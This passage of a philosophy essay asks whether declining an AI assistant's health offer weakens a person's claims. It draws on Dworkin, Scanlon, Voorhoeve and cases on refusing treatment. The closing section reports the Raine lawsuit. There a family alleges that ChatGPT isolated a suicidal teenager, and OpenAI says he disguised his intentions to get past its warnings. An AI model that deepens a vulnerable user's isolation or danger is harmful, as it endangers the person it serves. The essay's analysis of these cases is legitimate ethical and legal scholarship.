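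Observers in this study judged people harshly for not taking a way out, but for almost the opposite reason to the one Velleman predicts. They thought less of the people who stayed because those people seemed to *lack* agency. The study therefore doesn't show that people blame others for what they see as chosen. It also compared two real groups that differed in money and much else, and it did not vary whether anyone had a way out.

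The results support a different part of Velleman's argument, that people who ask for a person's reasons may give those reasons no weight. Staying to look after a neighbor is a reason and takes some resolve, but observers who expected a capable person to act independently saw it as passivity. People may say that Ana chose the outcome if she types "no", or that she never takes charge of anything if she swipes the message away.

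People can also suffer from having made a choice even when no one else blames them for it. In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar studied parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents usually made the decision, while in France the doctors did. In interviews, the American parents expressed more painful feelings about the decision, such as guilt, than the French parents. Since the two countries differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran three laboratory studies in which people imagined being in the parents' position. Those who made the decision themselves felt worse than those whose doctors made the same decision, but participants still did not want to give the decision up.

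These findings come close to Velleman's point that a person can be worse off for having a choice, whatever they choose. They also show why taking the choice away is not an easy fix, since people mind that too. But they concern only the choosers' feelings, not what other people thought of the parents. The parents' options were also both terrible, while Ana's choice is between an easy appointment and an unexamined mole, so nobody should expect her to feel as they did at the time of choosing. Any regret will come a year later, when she learns what she passed up.

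The experiment nearest to Ana's case involves AI, although the person who missed the warning was a doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. The results for the brain case included these:

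| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly three quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so people's judgments differed because of what the AI found. An insurer reading Ana's log might likewise judge her more harshly than a woman with the same melanoma and no assistant.

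Participants may, however, have been judging the radiologist's competence rather than blaming him for a choice. If an AI found the bleeding, it must have been visible on the scan, which is some evidence that a careful radiologist would have seen it too. A radiologist also has a duty to find what is on a patient's scan, while it is much less clear that Ana has a duty to anyone to have her skin checked. The experiment doesn't show that people blame patients for harm to themselves, or that they would be less willing to help those patients.

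Later work suggests that people don't penalize every rejection of an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice about the chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American adults gave an average of 5.45 to doctors who accepted the advice and 4.74 to doctors who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, too close to count as a real difference. A sample of 248 German doctors showed the same pattern.

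If people judge patients as they judge doctors, Ana would get more criticism than Helen, because a changing mole is a standard reason to see a dermatologist and a three-month pain program is more of a gamble. But people who knew that the patient had come to harm still rated even the doctors who rejected standard advice above the middle of the scale.

How carefully someone seems to have considered the matter may matter more. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up to the radiologist experiment, in which about 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thought the risk of blame pushes radiologists to agree with the machine: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A patient who expected her insurer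 to blame her in the same way would have a reason to accept every scan her assistant proposed, including some she would otherwise be right to refuse.

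## Whether refusing a remedy weakens a claim to help

An insurer that blames Ana for her melanoma may still have to pay for her treatment. Under Premise 5, the insurer would be excused, because a person who suffers a voluntary harm has a weaker claim on others, or none. The closest theory comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked in 1981 which inequalities a just society should make up for.

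### Gambles and insurance

Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* quotes his definition of option luck as how "deliberate and calculated gambles" turn out, which covers gains and losses from a risk that the person "should have anticipated and might have declined". Someone who loses money at roulette has bad option luck. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out, such as the bad luck of suddenly going blind from a genetic condition. Dworkin thought it would be unjust to tax lucky gamblers to repay unlucky ones.

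Dworkin also thought that insurance links brute luck to the luck of deliberate gambles. Suppose two people run the same risk of going blind, and both can buy good cover at a fair price. Only one buys it, and both go blind. Their blindness is brute luck. But the uninsured person is poorer than the other because she chose not to insure, and Dworkin counted that choice as a gamble too.

An offer of a remedy looks much like an offer of cheap insurance. Ana's mole changed through brute luck, but she could have escaped most of the danger once the assistant offered to book a dermatologist. A remedy does more than insurance, since a skin check would have stopped the melanoma, while insurance against blindness only compensates the person who goes blind. If Dworkin is right about insurance, then a user who receives two hundred good offers a year can blame very little on brute luck.

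Dworkin's reason is fairness. People who play safe give up the chance of winning to avoid the risk of losing, so it would be unfair if people who gamble could keep their winnings and pass on their losses. This doesn't imply that the losers deserve to lose or are being punished.

Ana's case is less clearly a gamble. If she swiped the message away without reading it, she didn't deliberately bet on anything, though an insurer could say she should have anticipated the risk. She also had little to gain by ignoring the message, at most a free morning and the price of the visit.

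### When the way out is a bad one

The claim about insurance is wrong when the insurance is bad. In Michael Otsuka's counterexample, insurance against going blind or insane costs too much or covers only part of the loss. Hyams reports another counterexample from the philosopher Nir Eyal. A woman lives in a county that has occasional earthquakes. She could move to one where they are even rarer, but moving would cost a lot, so she stays, and an earthquake destroys her home. She knew the risk and could have reduced it, yet it seems wrong to tell her that she gambled and lost.

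*Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities* (Vallentyne, 2002) describes two travelers in a storm who can each stop or keep going, and who know that this makes no difference to their risk. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. Their choice was free and fully informed, but it is irrelevant because neither option would have changed the odds. Now suppose that a traveler could avoid lightning by always lying on the ground. That might be sensible if forecasters had warned of a storm, but on most days it would be absurd, and not doing it seems no more relevant than choosing to stop.

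The usual fix is to add a condition of reasonable avoidability, which says that people have to bear a loss from a risk only if they could have avoided the risk without giving up more than they could fairly be expected to. This condition handles all three counterexamples. It also protects Ana in the case where she would have had to miss her rent to pay for the dermatologist.

Vallentyne points out a difficulty with redefining brute luck as whatever people cannot reasonably avoid. Suppose a woman can either get an education and have a wonderful life or become a drug addict and have a terrible one. Only the first choice is reasonable, so she cannot *reasonably* avoid the wonderful life. Her success would therefore count as brute luck, even though she chose it freely. Similarly, if seeing a dermatologist was the only reasonable choice, a woman who went and stayed healthy would count as merely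 lucky.

Avoidability also comes in degrees. In the encyclopedia's example, a farmer must choose between a 75% chance of losing a crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. The farmer could have avoided either loss, but the choice barely changed the chance of losing the crop, so most of the loss is brute luck. Likewise, turning down a treatment that would have lowered someone's risk of a disease from 20% to 19% should count for much less than turning down one that would have lowered it to 1%. Vallentyne doubts that there is a good way to divide a loss between the two kinds of luck, but any sensible rule must treat these two refusals differently.

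Finally, people may be able to avoid a danger they don't know about. A man in the late 1970s could have lowered his risk of AIDS by avoiding unprotected sex, but he could not have foreseen the disease. Vallentyne therefore suggests that a loss is brute luck to the extent that the person could not reasonably have influenced it *deliberately*. On this view, if nobody had told Ana about changing moles, she would have bad brute luck, despite the offer on her phone.

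### Whether anything justifies the repair

Most people would probably welcome these verdicts, but Hyams thinks that is not enough. He takes seriously Matthew Seligman's charge that defenders of such views are "gerrymandering" the line between choice and chance to fit their intuitions. If no principle supports reasonable avoidability, the intuitions behind it might be mistaken. Hyams examines the three justifications he considers most plausible and rejects all of them.

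The first appeals to authorship. Hyams sets it out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have to bear only those losses of which they are the authors.
2. People are the authors only of what they could reasonably have avoided.
3. Therefore, people have to bear only those losses that they could reasonably have avoided.

Hyams attacks the second premise with a kind of case devised by Harry Frankfurt. A man decides to do something entirely for his own reasons. He doesn't know that someone would have forced him to do it if he had been about to choose otherwise. Many philosophers think he is the author of what he did, and may be to blame for it, even though he could not have done anything else. If they are right, authorship doesn't require any alternative, let alone a reasonable one.

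Otsuka has argued that a person is to blame only if they could have acted blamelessly. But his own example shows that authorship doesn't require this. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, may have had no morally better option and be blameless. They still killed that person, and might feel guilty on meeting the family. Similarly, if Ana works through her budget and types "no", she is the author of her refusal, however bad her alternatives were.

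The second justification is that a choice between unreasonable options isn't voluntary. This relies on Serena Olsaretti's definition of voluntariness, which Hyams doesn't accept as independent support for a view about who should bear a loss. He adds that one version of the definition gets the earthquake case wrong. The woman stays because she finds her home reasonably good, so under that version she stays voluntarily and would have to bear her loss, which is the opposite of what a defender of reasonable avoidability wants.

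The third view is that people have a *claim* to a reasonable option. If they don't get it, others cannot hold the resulting loss against them. Versions of this view differ about what people can claim. Zofia Stemplowska, for example, holds that people have a claim to protection against a risk if their interest in being protected outweighs other people's interest in not providing the protection.

Hyams replies with an example from Richard Arneson. A man is determined not to take an umbrella to a picnic. Rain ruins the picnic, and there was no umbrella for him to take. The lack of an umbrella doesn't seem to improve his claim to compensation, since he would have got wet anyway. Defenders could limit their view to people who would have taken the reasonable option had it been available, but then they face the problem that Hyams found in Olsaretti's definition, since the answer depends on which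 option one imagines.

Hyams concludes that people who think risky choices reduce claims face a serious problem. They could drop the condition and hold people responsible for losses from all their risky choices, at least if nobody coerced them. Eric Rakowski comes closest to this view, but most philosophers find it hard to accept. Or they could treat the earthquake and lightning cases as reasons to give up the whole approach. Hyams allows that someone may find a better justification, but thinks nobody has yet.

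His first two objections are convincing. The umbrella example is weaker, because it shows only that the missing umbrella doesn't *improve* the man's claim, while Premise 5 says that refusing a remedy makes a claim *worse*. If the clinic would have turned Ana away, she didn't give up a skin check, and "you would have refused anyway" is a guess about her character. It seems unfair to reduce her claim over a choice nobody gave her. Hyams might reply that this only repeats the intuition he wants justified. Still, anyone who wants to reduce her claim should have to explain what she did to lose it. One natural answer, which Scanlon develops, is that she passed up a good enough opportunity.

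### Leaving people to their choices

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that the whole approach is too harsh. She imagined a driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. When the ambulance crew learn that he is at fault and has no insurance, they leave him to die. If bad option luck gives people no claim to help, it is hard to say what the crew did wrong.

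One reply is to guarantee everyone a minimum regardless of their choices. This would protect the driver, but Hyams points out that it doesn't answer every complaint about harshness. If the earthquake had cost the woman only a modest sum, she would be well above any minimum, yet it would still seem wrong to hold her decision to stay against her.

Anderson also objected to the judgments that such a system has to make about people. To apply premise 5 to Ana, an insurer would have to read her messages, decide which of two hundred offers she should have accepted, and ask her to explain herself. It could do this only because her assistant kept a log. A neighbor who paid just as little attention to her skin but never installed an assistant would have no refusals on record. Anderson argues instead that citizens owe one another the means of living as equals throughout their lives, and that nobody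 forfeits these by being imprudent.

A similar dispute concerns a motorcyclist who knowingly rides without a helmet and is badly hurt. The economist and philosopher Marc Fleurbaey thinks justice requires others to help him. According to the encyclopedia, people who side with Dworkin can answer that helping him is charity, because he would be making others pay for a risk he preferred to take. Vallentyne takes a middle position, that justice doesn't require such help but permits taxing lucky gamblers to help unlucky ones, as long as everyone knows the rules in advance.

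This compromise suits declined remedies well. Suppose 1,000 people turn down a $300 skin check, and five of them develop late-stage melanomas that each cost $120,000 more to treat than if doctors had caught them early. The refusals cost $600,000, or $600 per person who refused. If the five have to pay, they owe $120,000 each and the other 995 owe nothing, although all of them made the same choice. Charging everyone who refused $600 would protect the people who had their checks from these costs just as well, and nobody would go untreated. Dworkin might object that this takes away the option of gambling, but few people want to gamble on melanoma. The charge would also fall on people who never read the offer or had good reasons to refuse, which is a harder problem.

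Davies (2020), in *Responsibility and the limits of patient choice*, argues that anyone who wants to hold smokers responsible for their health costs should also hold some patients responsible for refusing treatment. Both choices can foreseeably create costs for other people. Patients may be better placed to choose responsibly, because a doctor explains their options, while teenagers who start smoking get no such explanation. Davies argues that it would be inconsistent to support the first policy and reject the second in every case, but he doesn't claim that either is justified.

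He also suggests several limits. Patients can reasonably give up some health for other things they value, or for other people. Some are under too much emotional pressure to choose well. Patients would have to know at the time both the medical risks of refusing and any penalty, such as a lower place in a queue. Even those who refuse unreasonably might keep their right to basic care and pay more toward it if they can afford to.

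None of the five versions of Ana would lose anything under these limits, because the assistant's message never mentioned a penalty.

### Deaf people who decline cochlear implants

The sharpest real-world dispute over premise 5 concerns cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. In *Deaf Culture, Cochlear Implants, and Elective Disability* (1998), Bonnie Tucker, a deaf law professor, argued that deaf people who decline an implant that would help them are choosing a disability. She held that they have every right to refuse surgery but should not expect society to pay for accommodations such as sign language interpreters.

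Her argument has some force. Suppose an office worker with poor eyesight refuses to wear glasses and asks the company to hire someone to read documents aloud. Most people would side with the company. Whether the same judgment applies to someone who refuses an implant depends on how much an implant resembles a pair of glasses.

One reply is that the comparison understates the risks and overstates the benefits. An implant requires surgery, which can cause complications and destroy hearing the person still has. Children who receive one early often learn to understand speech well, but adults who have been deaf since birth usually gain much less. Implants don't restore ordinary hearing, and many users still need captions or an interpreter in some settings. So a person who declines is responsible for at most the extra help they need as a result. This reply will weaken as implants improve.

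A second reply is that many deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own language and history. In *Letting the Deaf Be Deaf* (1997), Robert Crouch argued that a deaf child who grows up without an implant can gain a place in this community and doesn't face a life of isolation. For an adult who has spent forty years in it, an implant may provide a little hearing but require months of training and create some distance from friends. That is a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't settle who should pay for interpreters, since people can have good reasons for expensive choices.

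The reply from identity goes further, to the claim that deafness isn't a harm. If that's right, premise 5 doesn't apply. A supporter of Tucker can ask why people who don't consider themselves disabled should then receive help meant for disabled people. Anderson has a good answer. She observed that many deaf people don't mind being unable to hear, but object that everyone else has arranged communication in a way that leaves them out. On this view, an interpreter gives a deaf citizen equal access to a court or a hospital and isn't compensation for bad luck, so it matters much less whether the citizen could have avoided being deaf. An interpreter in court also helps the judge, who needs to understand a deaf witness.

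Much of the dispute is also about children, and there Tucker's argument fails for the simpler reason that a deaf baby doesn't decline anything. If the parents say no, their child may grow up with fewer options, but the parents' refusal cannot weaken the child's claim to an interpreter.

This leaves a fairly small group for whom the argument might work, such as adults who have recently lost their hearing, would benefit a lot from an implant and have no particular reason to refuse one. It might be fair to ask them to pay part of the cost of some services, but it would not be fair to leave them unable to follow their own trials.

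### Injured people who refuse treatment

Courts have long applied a limited version of premise 5. If a careless driver injures someone, the victim can claim damages, but not for losses they could have avoided by taking reasonable steps. Lawyers call this the duty to mitigate. Compeau (2020) explains in *The Price of God* that it is less a duty than a limit on what the victim can recover. Nobody can force the victim to have an operation, but the driver may not have to pay for the results of refusing one.

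The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Janiak v. Ippolito* (1985). Janiak injured a disc in his neck when another driver hit his car from behind. Surgery offered a 70% chance of complete recovery, but he was terrified of it, refused, and remained unable to work. The trial judge found the refusal unreasonable and cut off his damages for lost income from the date when surgery would probably have let him return to work. The higher courts agreed that the refusal was unreasonable but reduced those damages by only 70%, because the operation might have failed.

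The court put the burden of proof on the defendant, so Janiak did not have to show that his refusal was reasonable. Two years earlier, the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, had taken the opposite view. In *Selvanayagam v University of the West Indies* (1983), it held that a diabetic man had to justify turning down an operation, though it found that he had done so. The Canadian court declined to follow this decision, and the Privy Council itself returned the burden to the defendant in *Geest plc v Lansiquot* (2002). That seems fairer, because the defendant caused the injury and is the one trying to pay less.

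Canadian courts judge whether a refusal is reasonable by considering the treatment's risks, its potential benefit to the patient and the seriousness of the consequences of refusing. Drage, in *Refusing medical treatment*, describes a similar balancing of risks and benefits in English cases. If doctors disagree, a patient who follows any of their recommendations is not unreasonable. Fear excuses a refusal only if it comes from a condition that existed before the accident and left the patient unable to make a rational choice. Compeau adds that Canadian courts excuse people who cannot pay for the treatment, as in one version of Ana's case.

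These rules depend on whether a refusal was reasonable, not whether it was voluntary. A patient who turns down an operation because it could easily paralyze her makes a deliberate choice, but she can still recover full damages. A patient who carelessly forgets a follow-up appointment may lose some of her damages, even though she never chose the resulting harm. Premise 5 would give the wrong result in both cases.

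The rules also apply to the family that declined a filter after a factory leaked solvent into their well. The factory would have to prove that the family was unreasonable to refuse a filter that would have taken up half their kitchen. Even if it proved this, it would still owe them for any damage the filter could not have prevented.

### Refusing blood on religious grounds

Reasonableness is hardest to judge when a patient refuses for religious reasons. Most cases involve Jehovah's Witnesses, who believe the Bible forbids blood transfusions. *Blood and Judgment* (Carlson, 2004) begins with Thomas Branco, a Witness in Florida. He was pushing a stalled car off the road when a drunk driver crushed him against it. He refused blood and died shortly after surgeons amputated both his legs. The driver argued that the refusal had caused the death, but the courts upheld his conviction for manslaughter.

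Carlson found that American criminal courts consistently reject this argument, but civil courts often accept it. In *Munn v. Algee*, a man whose wife had refused blood after a car crash could not recover damages for her death, because the jury found that a transfusion would have saved her. Branco's family might have faced the same result if they had sued, even though a civil case requires less proof than a criminal one. Carlson notes that courts have excused patients who refused surgery out of fear or put it off for a year for no apparent reason. It is strange to treat those patients more leniently than someone who refuses out of religious conviction.

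Carlson describes three approaches:

- The jury ignores religion and asks whether the refusal was reasonable on medical grounds. The federal appeals court in *Munn* favored this approach, under which a Witness will usually lose.
- The jury asks whether the victim acted as a reasonable member of their faith would. A trial judge used this test in *Williams v. Bright*, in which a woman refused surgery that would have required blood and spent a year in a wheelchair. Under this approach, a sincere Witness will usually win.
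- The jury treats religion as one factor among others. The appeals court in *Williams* preferred this, because it thought the trial judge had in effect endorsed the woman's religion. The outcome then depends heavily on what the jurors think of her faith.

Carlson would avoid asking whether a crash victim's refusal of blood was reasonable. If a doctor makes a mistake while treating a crash victim, the driver who caused the crash is usually liable for that harm too. Carlson proposes treating the refusal the same way, as a further injury during treatment for which only the driver is at fault.

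Another proposal relies on the "thin skull" rule, which makes wrongdoers pay in full even if their victim was unusually fragile. *The Religious Beliefs of Tort Victims* (2007) argues that the rule should cover religious refusals. The law already makes wrongdoers pay for injuries to people who choose to rescue their victims, so the fact that a belief, unlike a thin skull, involves choice doesn't settle who pays. The article also distinguishes between asking people to give up what they find most fulfilling and asking them to do something they consider monstrous. A musician who skips treatment to take up a place at a conservatory would have to bear the cost, but a Witness would not, and neither would someone who refuses a drug because of how its makers treated animals. By the same reasoning, Ana could refuse an AI she thinks was built on stolen medical records and keep her full claim against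 whoever had injured her.

Canadian courts have not settled whether to treat religious beliefs as thin skulls. Compeau predicts that they probably will, at least for beliefs that people in a multicultural country should expect to encounter.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi would have the public pay the cost of religious refusals through general accident insurance. The 2007 article objects that this would make people subsidize beliefs they reject, and argues that only the person who caused the injury should have to pay. This is a reasonable objection to publicly compensating people for the extra harm, but a much less persuasive reason to withhold medical care, which public systems already provide to people whose habits and beliefs many taxpayers dislike.

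Most of Ana's possible claims are for care, since nobody caused her melanoma. The law of damages can show when a wrongdoer may pay less, but it doesn't imply that a hospital may provide less care. For example, when Branco refused blood, his surgeons operated without it.

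## Whether making an offer is enough to discharge the one who made it

Ana may also have a complaint against the company that made her assistant. The company could reply that it did enough by detecting the change in her mole and offering to book a dermatologist. But Claude Thomas had recommended a Pap smear to Rena Truman, and the court held that a jury could still find him negligent. Whether the company has a better defense depends on why giving people a choice can release anyone from blame.

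### The warning and the fence

The curious woman who climbed the fence at a toxic waste site comes from an example of Scanlon's. A town has to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes before it seeps into the water supply. Digging it up releases chemicals that can damage the lungs of people who are sensitive to them. The officials fence off the old site and the new one, wet down the waste, cover the trucks and warn everyone to stay indoors. Most people do, but one man never hears the warnings, despite the mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks, and goes out for his usual walk. The woman hears them but sneaks past the guards to see how the work is done. Both suffer lung damage.

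Scanlon stipulates that the officials did everything anyone could reasonably expect of them, so neither resident can complain about what happened. Yet the two cases seem different, because the woman knew the risk she was taking.

On the forfeiture view, the resident loses her complaint because she knowingly passed up a safe option, whether or not that was foolish. Scanlon imagines another resident who weighs the danger against her age and an outdoor project she cares about, and sensibly decides to keep working. On this view, she loses her complaint too. The view would suit the assistant's maker, which would only have to show that Ana knew the danger and said no.

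Scanlon prefers the value-of-choice view, which is based on what the officials did. The woman has no complaint because they gave her a good enough opportunity to stay safe. Her decision to climb the fence matters mainly because it shows she had that opportunity. Scanlon also describes a man who hears the warning, forgets it and exercises in his yard as the trucks go by. Like the gym member who forgot his shoes, he never made a choice, but Scanlon thinks he cannot complain if the officials did enough to warn and protect him.

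Voorhoeve points out that the case of the forgetful man doesn't refute the forfeiture view. On that view, a knowing choice is enough to lose a complaint, but it need not be the only way to lose one, and carelessness might be enough as well.

Scanlon has a better argument. People deciding what rules their town should follow know that they sometimes choose badly, even when they know better, so they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes. If a knowing choice removed every complaint, the officials would not need to put up the fence once everyone had read the leaflet.

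He also suggests that the choice seems so decisive because it comes last, after the fences and warnings are in place. People therefore notice the choice and overlook everything that made it fair to face.

### What a choice is worth

If an opportunity to choose is what releases the officials, its quality matters. Scanlon describes three kinds of value that having a choice can have, and each depends on the circumstances:

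- Predictive value: a diner who orders his own food will probably get something he likes. This is less likely if he is drunk, does not know the cuisine or wants to impress his friends, and then someone else might order better for him.
- Demonstrative value: a man wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, because his choice shows what he feels and knows about her. This value is small when a choice expresses nothing much, and it can be negative. Scanlon later gave the example of Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because then nobody could take the result to mean that she loved one child more.
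- Symbolic value: having a choice spares a person the insult of being treated as less than competent. A rule that takes the choice away from everyone is less insulting, since it doesn't single anybody out.

Only predictive value matters in the waste case, since nobody wants the chance to breathe in toxic dust for its own sake. A warning is then a safety measure like the fence, worth having because it keeps people indoors.

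Ana's choice has mostly predictive value too, although booking a visit without asking her would sacrifice some symbolic value. If she doesn't know what a changing mole can mean, her answer is a poor guide to what she will later be glad of, so having the choice benefits her little.

### Curious and Walker

Voorhoeve calls the woman Curious and the man who never hears the warning Walker, and turns the example into a choice between policies. The town can send everyone a plain warning, or spend more on each warning to make it vivid and reach slightly fewer people. In a third policy, it spends the money on a cover that traps most of the chemicals. The officials don't know who Curious and Walker will be, but they can predict that there will be one of each:

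| Policy | Curious | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone | Hears the warning, goes to look, gets incurable emphysema | Hears the warning and stays healthy |
| Vivid Warning | Hears the warning and stays healthy | Never hears it, suffers severe and permanent damage |
| Low Emissions | Stays home, since the cover leaves nothing to see | Never hears the warning, coughs for a week |

Voorhoeve thinks most people would prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning, because under Inform Everyone Curious can at least avoid the harm. He argues that Scanlon cannot explain this preference. If a warning is worth only the protection it gives, the plain warning was worth nothing to Curious, who went to the site because of it. Scanlon answers that warnings benefit people in general, and that finding out what each person needs would cost too much. Voorhoeve replies that governments already collect information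 about how people respond to warnings. For example, they replace written health warnings on cigarette packs with pictures because pictures work better.

The forfeiture view can explain the preference, but it is badly wrong about Low Emissions. If Curious has no complaint about her emphysema and Walker has one about his cough, the town should choose Inform Everyone and let her get emphysema to spare him the cough, which hardly anyone would accept.

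Voorhoeve instead considers how disposed a person is to choose well. On his view, an opportunity is worth more if it lets someone reach better outcomes, and less if it exposes them to a serious harm that they are likely to choose. Under Inform Everyone, Curious's opportunity is better than certain illness but worth less than it would be to someone without her temptation. The town should therefore prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning, but prefer Low Emissions to both. When people cannot reasonably avoid a harm, as Walker can't without a warning, Voorhoeve considers only how they end up.

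Stemplowska rejects a judgment that Scanlon and Voorhoeve share, that Curious has less of a complaint than Walker. Scanlon had compared a warning to a vaccine that works for 95% of people. It lowers everyone's risk as far as anyone can tell beforehand, so the people who fall ill anyway cannot say that nobody protected them. Stemplowska gives three replies:

- We often know who will ignore a warning. Most of us could name someone who will text while driving if they have a phone and a car. Warning that person is like handing out a medicine to people we know it won't help.
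- Curious went to the site *because* of the warning. A closer comparison is a vaccine that always prevents the disease but has a side effect that kills 5% of people. Those people would have a complaint.
- Suppose that officials give a perfect vaccine to 95% of people, picked at random, and a placebo to everyone else. Each person starts with the same 95% chance of protection as under Scanlon's vaccine. If those who got the placebo can complain, then so can those whose bodies did not respond to Scanlon's vaccine, and so can Curious.

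Stemplowska would hold people responsible for harm to themselves in far fewer cases, when they take a risk with no regard for the unfair costs they will impose on others. Her example is someone who climbs the fence out of curiosity, counting on a free health service to look after her.

Stemplowska assumes that earlier causes make everything people do inevitable, and someone who believes in free will can object that Curious really could have stayed at home. But this objection doesn't answer her first two replies. If a warning matters because it makes harm less likely, it does little for a person who will predictably ignore it, and it makes harm more likely for a person it attracts to the danger, even if both were free to act differently.

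### What the company did for Ana

The company that makes the assistant has a stronger defense than the officials in one respect, because their own work released the chemicals, while the assistant did not make Ana's mole change. A stranger on a beach who tells her to get it looked at has already done more than anyone could demand. But if the company sells the assistant as something that watches over people's health, and Ana stopped checking her own skin because she trusted it, the company owes her more than the stranger does and has to do more before it can blame the outcome on her.

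Suppose 1,000 users have moles like Ana's. A vague message would lead 200 of them to book a visit, while one that explains what a changing mole can mean would lead those 200 and another 400 to book. If the company sends the vague message, 400 users miss a visit they would have made had it written two more sentences, even though it can truthfully say that all 1,000 had the choice. Some of the 400 may have thought about the offer and typed "no", but that doesn't make the offer any better.

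The other 400 would have stayed at home whichever message they got, so the company might say that its vague message did them no harm. That may be true, but it doesn't mean the company did enough for them, and the company would have trouble showing which people these were.

The company may also know much more about Ana than the officials know about Curious. Scanlon can defend a general warning partly because it would be expensive to find out how each resident will react. But an assistant may have a record of every message Ana has swiped away. If she has never opened a health message after 9 p.m. and the assistant sends this one at 11, the company cannot claim it had no way of knowing she would miss it.

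Repeating the same message does little to solve the problem. If half of all users act on one reminder in ten and the other half never act on any, the first reminder has a 5% chance of working. Someone who has ignored forty reminders almost certainly belongs to the half who never act, so the forty-first has only about a 1 in 700 chance. A log of forty offers looks like a great deal of effort, but the last twenty or so did little to help the user.

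This doesn't mean the company must do whatever it takes. Scanlon thinks there is a limit to how much trouble and expense people must take on for one another, and most people don't want others to supervise their choices closely. The assistant could call Ana's sister, but that would violate Ana's privacy. Further warnings don't always help either, because each one takes attention from the other messages she has to read.

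An offer can therefore be enough even if the person never really refuses it. If the assistant explains the danger clearly, makes booking easy and sends a sensible reminder, and Ana means to go but forgets, she is like the man exercising in his yard. Her melanoma is not voluntary, but the company may not be at fault. Even if she refuses voluntarily, the company can be seriously at fault if it did much less for her than it should have.

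### OpenAI's defense in the Raine case

OpenAI has already cited in court a record of its chatbot's offers of help. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from the people he loved when he told it about his mental health.

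OpenAI responded in a court filing on November 25, 2025, that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. It also argued that he had violated its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

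The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). A month before OpenAI's filing, the family had amended its complaint to allege intentional misconduct. The family claimed that OpenAI had relaxed safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam died (TIME, 2025). It also says that the company told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*).

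The case is still at an early stage. Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 similar lawsuits (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, the judge now in charge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

If OpenAI's count is right, it contradicts any claim that ChatGPT never encouraged him to get help. Directing someone in danger to a crisis line is also a sensible thing for a chatbot to do. But the number of referrals doesn't show how much they protected him. If dozens had not led him to safety, there was less and less reason to expect that another would.

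Adam was also a teenager who, by OpenAI's account, had a long history of suicidal thoughts. Scanlon thinks a long-term contract should not bind a 14-year-old who signs it without an adult's guidance, because the risk of a bad choice is too high at that age, even though many 14-year-olds choose wisely. Voorhoeve says that even a defender of the forfeiture view can agree, because that view applies only to people with enough experience, self-control and ability to think calmly about the consequences. Adam was two years older, but a suicidal crisis can take away those abilities at any age. On either view, a company has little reason to treat a refusal in those circumstances as releasing it from blame.

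He may not have refused at all. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said in its filing that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted, and that they had ignored him. If what he said was true, he had tried at least part of what ChatGPT recommended and it had not worked, though OpenAI may have meant to show that others had missed chances to help. A person who asks for help and gets no response has not declined it. After he told ChatGPT this, advising him again to turn to the people around him offered him much less than it had the first time.

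OpenAI's best reply is probably that he hid his intentions. This would reduce what anyone could fairly expect of the company, because it is hard to protect someone from a danger they conceal. But more than 100 referrals suggest that the model often detected that something was wrong, which makes the reply less convincing. According to Daily Journal, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge who refused to pause a related wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, noted that a claim of failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about.

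The family's main allegation, however, is that ChatGPT made the danger worse, and OpenAI cannot answer that with a record of referrals alone. Officials who put up a hundred warning signs and then took down part of the fence could not defend themselves by counting the signs. OpenAI is in a similar position if it weakened its safeguards, as the family says, but the referrals count for more if it did not. OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, and said in December 2025, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. Those transcripts should show what ChatGPT said before and after each referral, which the number of referrals does not.

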